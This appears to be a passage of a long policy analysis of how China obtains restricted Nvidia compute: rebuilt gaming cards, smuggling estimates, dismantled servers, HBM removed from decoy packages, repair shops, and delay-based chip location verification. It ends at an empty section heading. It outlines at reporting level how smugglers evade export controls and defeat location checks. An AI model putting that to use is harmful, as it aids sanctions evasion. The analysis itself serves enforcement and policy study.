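Slow links between cards already delay training with only eight cards. If each card holds a copy of a 3-billion-parameter model and trains it on different text, the cards have to combine their corrections after every step. The corrections take up 6 GB at two bytes each, and with the standard way of sharing them, each card sends about 10.5 GB. PCI Express carries 32 GB a second in each direction, so the exchange takes about a third of a second. H100s connected by NVLink need about a fortieth of a second. Developers can give each card more work between exchanges,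 so that the exchanges take up a smaller share of the time. This works less well when the model is too big for one card and the cards have to pass results back and forth within every step.

Chinese firms were still grouping gaming chips into makeshift clusters, according to AI Business. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called this desperate and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife. Nvidia told the Financial Times that taking gaming cards apart was "not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI". Nvidia had reasons to play down the practice, since it would rather sell accelerators and this use of gaming cards might bring further restrictions on them. The table supports Nvidia's claim for training large models. The claim is much weaker for running models that fit on one card, because each card can then serve its own users almost independently of the others.

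A 2025 analyst note described China's capacity for running models as still "largely dependent" on the RTX 5090 and on Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H100 and H20, along with some local chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) took the claim from a post on X about the analysts' trip to Asia. Because the claim is secondhand and includes no count of cards, it is weak evidence of how much the RTX 5090 contributed.

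### Four thousand cards a month in H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured by the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. For the factory's output in December 2023, if all the cards were RTX 4090s, the conversion is:

661 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion = 0.334 H100-equivalents per card

4,000 cards × 0.334 = about 1,340 H100-equivalents a month

1,340 × 24 months = about 32,000 H100-equivalents in two years

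This conversion favours the rebuilt cards. In the 16-bit mode used for training, each card is worth only a sixth of an H100, so a month's output falls to about 670 H100-equivalents. This unit also leaves out memory and connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the H20 as an example, since it scores badly but is arguably better than an H100 at running models. The same article puts China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity rented abroad. At the more favourable rate, a factory that rebuilt 4,000 cards every month would add about 16,000 H100-equivalents in a year, or 0.6 percent of that total.

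Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Two years of work at the December 2023 rate would equal about 5 percent of the median, or 11 percent of the lower bound. Matching the median would have required about 20 factories of this size to run without interruption for two years, with some two million RTX 4090s to take apart. The evidence on the RTX 4090 trade does not suggest activity close to that scale.

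Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China, and smuggling that nobody noticed. The last adjustment is the most uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate from the export side was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

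On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for companies that arranged their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. A simulation drew thousands of random values for all the uncertain quantities, and Epoch AI averaged the results of the two sides, with more weight on the export side.

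The two methods agree, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement gives only limited support to either estimate. The export estimate also depends heavily on two alleged schemes to divert whole servers, which account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in the cases Epoch AI lists.

Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and puts diversion at less than half a percent in recent court cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases miss smuggling that goes undetected, so this figure is closer to a minimum. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts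 this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either number would be above the top of Epoch AI's range in H100-equivalents, but SemiAnalysis hasn't published its count of chips, and its estimate may include some that arrived in 2026. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes a figure of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's April report has 466,000, and Fernholz doesn't explain the difference. If any of the larger estimates is right, the RTX 4090 factory's output is even smaller by comparison.

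Epoch AI's estimate does not include rebuilt gaming cards. The cases it lists involve accelerators such as the A100, H100 and B200. Epoch AI derives its wider count of Nvidia chips from the company's data-centre revenue, which Nvidia reports separately from gaming sales. ChinaTalk's list of lawful imports has no gaming cards either. A lawfully imported RTX 4090 used in a Chinese server therefore adds to the country's AI computing without appearing in any of these totals.

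### Gaming-class processors in the trade records

A workshop that can buy loose processors doesn't have to remove them from gaming cards and risk ruining them. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, has found possible signs of such a trade. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

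Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the chips in these records included A100s, H100s and the AD102 series, the die used in the RTX 4090. The AD102 code name suggests, but doesn't prove, that these were loose processors, because a trader shipping finished cards would more naturally list them by product name. The AD102 chips may not have been gaming parts, since Nvidia's server and workstation cards use the same die.

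Some shipments went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants, so processors can pass through for legitimate reasons. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, handled most of the imports. Profit New's trade reached $8.7 million in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. The records for some of the most valuable shipments had no entries for weight, freight or insurance, and the declared values were suspiciously round.

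The documented quantities are small. Tom's Hardware gives no breakdown by chip, but if the whole $13.4 million went on AD102 processors at $800 each, half the list price of a finished RTX 4090, it would buy 16,750 processors, or about 5,600 H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower, since part of the money went on A100s and H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the documents. Its figures show that a supply route exists but are little help in estimating how many chips pass through it.

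C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The average price was about $30,000, so these buyers were apparently able to get data-centre accelerators rather than rebuilt gaming cards.

### A million cards in 2026

Demand for gaming and workstation chips is much higher than when the first factories opened. By October 2026, Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million of them that year, mostly RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Chinese buyers could expect about 3.5 million domestic AI chips that year, but demand was more than five million.

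These purchases are large even in H100-equivalents. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090, but that figure counts 4-bit operations and includes a shortcut that skips zeros. At 8 bits and without the shortcut, the figure is 838 trillion, or 0.42 of an H100. A card below the US processing limit of 4,800 can supply at most 0.30 of an H100. A million cards would come to roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents if most were below the limit, and 420,000 if all were RTX 5090s. Both totals exceed the low end of Epoch AI's range for two years of smuggling.

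However, only some of these cards can have been rebuilt. Nvidia's workstation cards have more memory than its gaming cards, and most already have two-slot coolers, so there is little reason to rebuild them. The rest are RTX 5090s, for which the report gives no separate figure. It is also unclear how RTX 5090s could be among purchases that the newspaper describes as compliant with US rules, unless the newspaper is including the slower RTX 5090D.

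The total helps test the claim that Chinese factories convert thousands of RTX 5090s every day. At 2,000 a day, they would have converted 600,000 in 300 days, more than half of all the gaming and workstation chips in the Financial Times count. The workshops may have other customers, but a rate that high seems unlikely. At a tenth of that rate, 200 a day, they would have converted 60,000 cards over the same period, or about 25,000 H100-equivalents. The October footage, which shows hundreds of cards in one factory, would be consistent with that lower rate.

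Rented computing is still a much bigger source than rebuilt cards for the most advanced work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s in data centres abroad. Developers can use these large clusters, which have fast connections, for training runs that no collection of gaming cards could handle.

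The workshops' best customers may eventually prefer a card that needs no rebuilding. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500, which has 84 GB of memory, to comply with the export rules. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies have ordered more than three million of these cards at about $11,400 each, mainly to run models. But one person familiar with the orders said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. At that rate, the three companies would receive about 150,000 to 300,000 cards, and smaller buyers would still have reason to buy rebuilt cards from Shenzhen workshops.

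## Can workshops do the same with data-centre chips and their memory?

Data-centre accelerators are harder to rebuild than gaming cards because their memory is in the same package as the processor. Most people who deal in smuggled accelerators never need to open that package. Traders take whole servers apart to get them into China, and repair firms in Shenzhen fix the ones that break down. Some workshops reportedly remove the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from packages and sell it, which takes more skill than any step in rebuilding a gaming card.

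### Servers taken apart abroad

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. Six unnamed people told the site that smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries that are allowed to buy them, dismantled the servers there and imported the equipment in pieces.

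According to DIGITIMES, shell companies in Southeast Asia bought the servers and assembled them into full data centres, which passed on-site audits by the manufacturers that build servers around Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* adds that the smugglers then took the installation apart rack by rack and carried the servers over the border in suitcases. They preferred servers with eight chips to Nvidia's much larger rack systems because the small servers are easier to transport and maintain, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

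Taking an eight-chip server apart and reassembling it requires no soldering. Each accelerator is on its own module, which is bolted to a shared baseboard so that technicians can replace it if it fails. Anyone who maintains servers for a living can remove and refit the modules. The processor, its memory and its board stay together throughout, so a dismantled server is much better evidence about customs checks than about hardware skill.

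Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had received no tips or evidence of "phantom datacenters" that smugglers had built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it pursues every tip. Its statement covers only the fake data centres and leaves open whether DeepSeek has Blackwell chips. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to DIGITIMES.

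Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior US official, also unnamed, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, so the account of the dismantled servers still depends on The Information's six sources. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" of its use of American chips. Reuters doesn't explain the phrase, which could refer to traces in the software that DeepSeek publishes with its models, so it isn't evidence that the company can alter a chip.

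A loan provides better evidence that Blackwell hardware reaches China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story from November 2026, describes filings in which a Shanghai company pledged an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg entered the serial number from the filings into a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a rack of this type from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it. The rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. Nobody has established whether this one arrived whole or in parts.

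### The repair trade

Industry sources told Reuters that an accelerator running day and night typically lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. In other countries, it usually replaces a defective chip under its three-year warranty.

Independent firms do this work instead. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites two such firms in Shenzhen, which say there are around a dozen. Both mainly repair H100s, but also A100s and other chips. The co-owner of one said his firm had repaired Nvidia's gaming processors for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was strong enough for the owners to set up a separate company, which now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. The other firm moved from renting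 out processors to repairing them in 2025 and says it can handle up to 200 a month.

The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault, and the smaller one charges about 10 percent of the chip's original price. At those rates, a customer can pay for a fair number of failed repairs before buying new chips would have been cheaper. The larger firm also advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, where it simulates a customer's data centre. If each server takes eight accelerators, the room could hold 2,048 of them, or four months of the firm's work. That is a lot of capacity for the firm's workload, which could be because it tests each chip for a long time or built the room partly to impress customers.

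The repair figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips the two firms could keep running:

700 repairs a month × 12 = 8,400 a year

8,400 × 2 to 5 years between repairs = about 17,000 to 42,000 chips

These are the firms' own claims about their maximum capacity, and both asked Reuters not to name them. Repairing the chips is legal in China, but the owners didn't want attention from either government. The estimate is also a poor measure of smuggling, because many of the oldest chips in Chinese data centres are there lawfully. Nvidia sold the A100 for more than two years before the United States banned its sale to China in 2022.

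The work consists of software tests, fan repairs, replacement of broken parts, and the diagnosis and repair of faults in the circuit board and memory. A firm with long experience of gaming cards already knows much of this, since an accelerator's module also has power circuits and a soldered package. Memory repair is harder to explain. To fix an H100's memory, a repairer would have to open the package, replace it entirely or use the spare memory that the chip keeps for such faults. Reuters doesn't say which method the firms use, but fees of $1,400 to $2,800 are far too low to include a replacement H100 package. The report is therefore good evidence that these firms can repair boards, but much weaker evidence that they can work inside a package.

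Nvidia said that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair firms' customers evidently think repairs are worth paying for. Neither side has published figures on how many chips work after repair or how long they last.

### Memory that is legal only inside a package

A workshop that removes HBM from a package usually wants to sell it, because Chinese chip designers need it for their own accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, although one, CXMT, has reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, a recent type.

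The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. The rule defines the controlled memory by its bandwidth density, which is the amount of data it transfers per second divided by the area it covers. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack transfers about 1,200 gigabytes a second and covers about 120 square millimetres:

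1,200 ÷ 120 = 10 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Since 31 December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send loose stacks to China, and officials refuse applications by default if the buyer is Chinese.

The control exempts a package that contains both HBM and a processor if processing is the package's "dominant function". The bureau reasoned that other rules already restrict packages with powerful processors. To prevent one misuse of the exemption, it kept the control on HBM attached to a chip that is merely an interface for the memory. But the rules on processors depend mainly on computing speed, so a package with a slow processor can fall outside them however good its memory is. The exemption works as intended only if the memory stays in the package.

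Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report for SemiAnalysis, alleged that companies in Taiwan were already exploiting this. They said that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, was supplying an older type of HBM to the chip-design firm Faraday. Faraday had a contractor package it with a cheap processor and shipped the result to China, where the buyers could desolder the memory. They noted that CoAsia's revenue had jumped just after the restrictions began. They also suspected that the packages used weak solder with a low melting point to make the memory easy to remove, but they presented this as their opinion and cited no teardown.

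Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI accelerators. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought the shipments had stopped. Grunewald and Akula (2026) explain in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that SemiAnalysis based this on the companies' revenues returning to normal, and warn that others will probably try the same thing because the incentive remains.

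### Why HBM is harder to remove than a gaming processor

Wang's claim is plausible for an ordinary accelerator. Manufacturers make a gaming processor's package to be soldered to a board, with solder balls about half a millimetre wide. An HBM stack is much more delicate. Grunewald and Akula describe vertical connections that run through its memory dies to a logic die at the bottom. The stack and the processor share a base called an interposer, which is a thin piece of silicon.

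Thousands of solder bumps, each a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, join the stack to the interposer. In an ordinary accelerator, the manufacturer fills the gaps around these bumps with a hard resin that doesn't melt when the solder does. The memory dies are thinner than paper, and the stack can warp or crack if a technician heats it too fast or for too long, as the Korean broadcaster SBS News reports. A gaming card's memory chips are sturdier, and a workshop that ruins one can replace it for about $24.

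Recovered stacks also need much more work than a gaming processor does. Someone has to clean thousands of tiny contacts, test the memory and mount it beside a new processor, which requires the equipment of a chip-packaging plant. Press accounts of the trade describe how workshops remove the stacks but not how anyone reuses them.

### Decoy processors in Shenzhen

In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a larger version of the same scheme, with newer memory. One smuggler with a background in the Korean chip industry owns a firm that designs processors too weak for data centres, which gives it a reason to order HBM in bulk. According to TechRadar's summary, packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the memory to these processors, and the firm ships the packages to Hong Kong as ordinary processors.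 Couriers and commuters then take them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops in Shenzhen remove the memory and throw the processors away.

A broker in Shenzhen said an HBM3E stack now sells for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. An accelerator needs six to eight stacks, so the memory for one would cost $24,000 to $32,000. The buyers are mainly Huawei customers. According to SBS News, people familiar with Huawei's supply chain said the company had told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK hynix memory. They said it had also asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

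It is unclear whether the shipments are legal. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* presents the packages as legal exports, and Patel and colleagues called the earlier ones technically allowed. TechRadar objects that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package that people buy only for its memory. The bureau has not said publicly how it would classify such a package. Its rule also requires a licence for transfers of loose HBM within China, so selling a recovered stack in Shenzhen would appear to break US law even if the shipment did not.

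The account of the workshops comes mainly from anonymous dealers. TechRadar notes that it includes no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The smuggler told The Information that imitators were now using his route, that he expected a crackdown and that he planned to sell most of his stake in the firm next year. He may speak more freely because he is leaving the business, but he may also exaggerate its success to attract a buyer.

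SK hynix said it complies with US and South Korean export rules and has not supplied Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020. Samsung had not commented on the report when TechRadar covered it. According to GMX, Samsung had said a year earlier, after its memory turned up in Huawei chips, that it "continues to strictly comply" with the rules. Both companies' statements are consistent with the smuggler's account, since both could have sold the memory to a design firm without knowing where it would end up.

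South Korean customs figures offer only loose support. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) reports that officials had found about $560 million in trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips shipped without permission or under false declarations. The figures do not show how much of this was HBM.

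### What the losses imply

Every account describes a high failure rate and a trade that pays anyway. Both can be true because of the price. None of the accounts gives the smuggler's costs, but suppose that a stack, its share of the decoy processor, the packaging and the transport come to $1,000. The share of stacks that has to survive is then:

$1,000 ÷ $4,000 = 25 percent

A workshop could ruin three out of every four stacks and still recover those costs, though not its wages. If the costs were $2,000, half the stacks would have to survive. At $500 a stack, which fits the broker's description of prices a year earlier, the business would lose money even if every stack came off intact. The trade may therefore have grown more because of the shortage than because of any improvement in technique.

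The workshops also have an easier job than someone who wants to change an accelerator's memory and keep using the accelerator, because they can throw the processor away and HBM3E stacks are interchangeable. If the smuggler's packaging companies attach the memory loosely, as Patel and colleagues suspected in the earlier case, the hardest part of the work is already done when the package reaches Shenzhen.

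Memory may also be salvaged from chips that make it harder to remove. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* says that brokers also sell memory from old Nvidia accelerators, which were not designed to have it removed. If those salvaged stacks work, Wang was wrong about ordinary packages too. But the article makes this claim in a single remark and gives no quantities or tests of the recovered memory.

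Recovered HBM is probably a small part of China's supply so far. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks, seven million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the restrictions being announced and taking effect. That is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Buying 1 percent as many stacks at $4,000 each would cost $520 million. But SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, so recovered memory could matter more from now on.

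### Which abilities are established?

| Ability | Best evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle an AI server and reassemble it elsewhere | Ordinary maintenance practice | Certain, though DeepSeek's case rests on unnamed sources |
| Repair an accelerator's board | Interviews with two repair firms | Shown, with no figures on quality |
| Move a processor's package to another board | Films and teardowns of gaming cards | Shown for gaming cards, likely for accelerators |
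| Recover HBM from a decoy package | Anonymous dealers and an earlier analysts' report | Probable, with heavy losses |
| Recover HBM from an ordinary accelerator | One remark about brokers' stock | Possible |
| Replace HBM and keep the processor working | None | Not shown |
| Alter the circuits inside a die | None | Not shown |
| Extract an identity key from a die | None | Not shown |

The workshops have so far shown that they can work on joints that a manufacturer soldered or screwed together. The right heat or tool will separate the parts, and most of the skill lies in not damaging them. A die has no such joints. Its finest wires are roughly a thousand times narrower than the bumps under an HBM stack, and a technician with a rework station can neither see nor change them. Reading a key or rerouting a circuit takes the kind of microscopes and ion beams that chip companies use to investigate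 faulty designs. How well a chip's protections resist such equipment is a separate question.

The lack of evidence for these last two abilities is a stronger sign that the workshops lack them than that nobody in China has them. Repair shops and board makers advertise because they need customers, and a Shenzhen firm that could read Nvidia's keys would have something valuable to sell. A state laboratory that could read them would have strong reason to keep it secret.

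## How would a chip's location be tracked after sale?

An AI chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the company that will use it, and any of these sales can lead to diversion. After the last sale, US officials have no routine way of knowing where the chip is. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade and licence records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. The most developed proposal for locating chips after sale uses the identity key inside the die to verify a chip's approximate location.

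### Timing a signed reply

Researchers call the method delay-based location verification. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, measures how long a chip takes to send back a signature that only that chip can produce:

1. The landmark server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip over the internet and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and returns the signature.
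3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against the public key that the maker has on file for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The fresh number keeps the owner from leaving a prepared answer on a computer near the server. The conversion is:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

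Processing time is the time the chip needs to produce the signature. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for about 100 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply after 6 milliseconds, once it has subtracted the processing time:

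200 km per millisecond × 6 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip could be there. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre. The chip could also be in Singapore itself or in parts of Indonesia, so the reply doesn't identify the data centre or even the country.

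For export enforcement, it may be enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes this from the harder problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world. The report considers a software solution to the easier problem feasible in the near future and probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, although it lists several open questions that researchers would first have to settle.

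Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. IAPS cites a method with a median error of less than 10 kilometres where servers are plentiful and well placed. But most of this research comes from cloud storage, where the worst adversary considered is a company that moves customers' data abroad to save money. It rarely considers owners who work hard to deceive the servers.

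### Why a chip can't pretend to be closer

The owner controls the network around the chip and can delay a reply for as long as he likes, but this makes the chip look farther away and enlarges the circle of possible locations. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen needs it to look closer than it is, as if it were near Singapore, and no equipment can get a signal from one city to the other and back in 6 milliseconds.

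He could put a computer in Singapore to receive the random number, but that computer can't sign it. It would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which again takes at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply therefore rules out a chip being in China, but a slow one could come from China or from Malaysia over a bad connection. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual reply time and investigating sudden changes, although a data centre could also cause one by switching network provider. A chip that stops replying is also worth investigating.

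All this assumes that the key has stayed inside its chip. If someone copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer would answer on time for a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark server could not detect the substitution. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, accept that an attacker with physical access might extract the key, and propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Telling apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model would be much harder.

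### Detours and nearby borders

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart, and went back from Munich to Stockholm on the way. Detours like this lengthen the reply time and enlarge the circle in which the chip could be, so the landmark servers have to be reasonably close to the chips.

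In much of Southeast Asia, the test leaves a wide margin for slow replies. Mainland China and Hainan are more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the Singapore server can rule out both for any chip that replies within 18 milliseconds. The Kuala Lumpur chip in the example could take three times as long to reply and still pass.

Hanoi is a harder case because it is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark server in the city could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the reply took about 1.4 milliseconds or less. IAPS gives the similar example of Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

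At such short distances the processing time matters, because an error of one millisecond shifts the limit by 100 kilometres. The server should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracts more, it draws the circle too small and may clear a chip that is across the border. If it subtracts nothing, the result is safe, but the circle can be too large to be useful. A signing time of 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 kilometres to its radius.

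An attacker could also exploit the assumed signal speed by using radio links, which carry signals at close to 300,000 kilometres a second, 50% faster than fibre. At that speed, the 6-millisecond reply allows for a distance of 900 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen. Nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS found in trials with real connections that chips at their declared locations would often fail such a test, perhaps more than half the time.

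A verifier could instead assume normal internet delays, which gives smaller circles. But an owner could then cheat by using dark fibre, which is unused cable that companies rent for private traffic. Its signals avoid congestion and detours, so they arrive sooner than the verifier expects. More landmark servers would ease this trade-off, since a server in the same city as the chip gets a fast reply, which gives a small circle even under the strict limit.

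IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only tracking system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate excludes the staff needed to follow up on suspicious results, who would probably cost more.

### Satellites and network addresses

Another option is GPS, which is accurate to about three metres under good conditions. But a receiver needs a clear satellite signal, which it often can't get inside a data centre. It also can't distinguish genuine signals from fake ones, and IAPS cites researchers who spent about $200 building a device to fake them.

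A chip's internet address gives a rough location at almost no cost, but the owner can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. In October 2026 the security firm Lava listed 4,724 Nvidia processors, including 32 restricted B300s, that it had found through unprotected monitoring software at Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) relays Lava's warning that a proxy could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China. A smuggler could just as easily use a proxy to make chips in China appear to be elsewhere.

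Lava's list also included 1,156 RTX 4090s and 160 RTX 4090Ds, together 28 percent of the total. The tool that revealed them is widely used in AI servers, so this is some of the better evidence that Chinese operators run gaming processors in servers, although it doesn't show whether workshops had rebuilt the cards.

### Inspectors, video calls, sworn statements and hidden trackers

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of checking a chip's location in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their view, only physical inspections and timed replies currently meet all four conditions. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and the other forms of geolocation all fail on security, and some also fail on accuracy or verifiability.

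They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The simulation relies on assumptions about prices and smugglers, but a result that holds in every scenario is unlikely to depend on one doubtful number. The three researchers still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious replies, and Feldgoise said that timed replies have "serious limitations".

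On-site inspection lets an official see and count the hardware. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends it mainly for high-risk exports because it takes so much labour. The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully make up for this.

US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as an intermediary, and that roughly $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors also alleged in the indictment that the accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors. An inspector could detect replicas by sending every server a random number to sign, because a replica doesn't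 contain the signing keys.

It is harder to stop smugglers from moving chips after an inspection, as they did in DIGITIMES' account of DeepSeek's supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently said that his company had counted all its processors at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even a perfect count would not show whether chips were moved afterward.

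Video inspections cost less because an auditor can direct a walk through the data centre from anywhere. Avellar warns that the operator can stage the scene or generate the video with AI. A sworn statement is cheaper still, but its only independent value is making the signer liable for a lie, which does little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear within a year.

Hidden trackers work without the buyer's cooperation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes two people with direct knowledge who said that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion. Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites people in the supply chain who said the devices are typically in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish how often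 investigators use them. A tracker in the packaging stays behind when someone unpacks the servers.

| Method | Period it covers | Whose help it needs | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The day of the visit | The data-centre operator | Move the chips afterwards, or show replicas |
| Video inspection | The day of the call | The data-centre operator | Stage or generate the video |
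| Sworn statement | The day of signing | The buyer | Lie |
| Tracker in the packaging | Shipping | None from the buyer | Repack the servers |
| Timed signed reply | Whenever the chip is online | The operator, who has to connect it | Extract the key, or keep the chip offline |

Trackers complement timed replies well because a chip in a crate has no power and can't reply. Avellar considers shipping and warehousing the main gap in the timing method. She suggests using timed replies for routine monitoring and sending an inspector, or asking for a video, when something looks wrong. In a case like the one DIGITIMES describes, the landmark servers would have received normal replies from Southeast Asia and then none at all. Officials would have known within days that the chips were missing, though not where they had gone.

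### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

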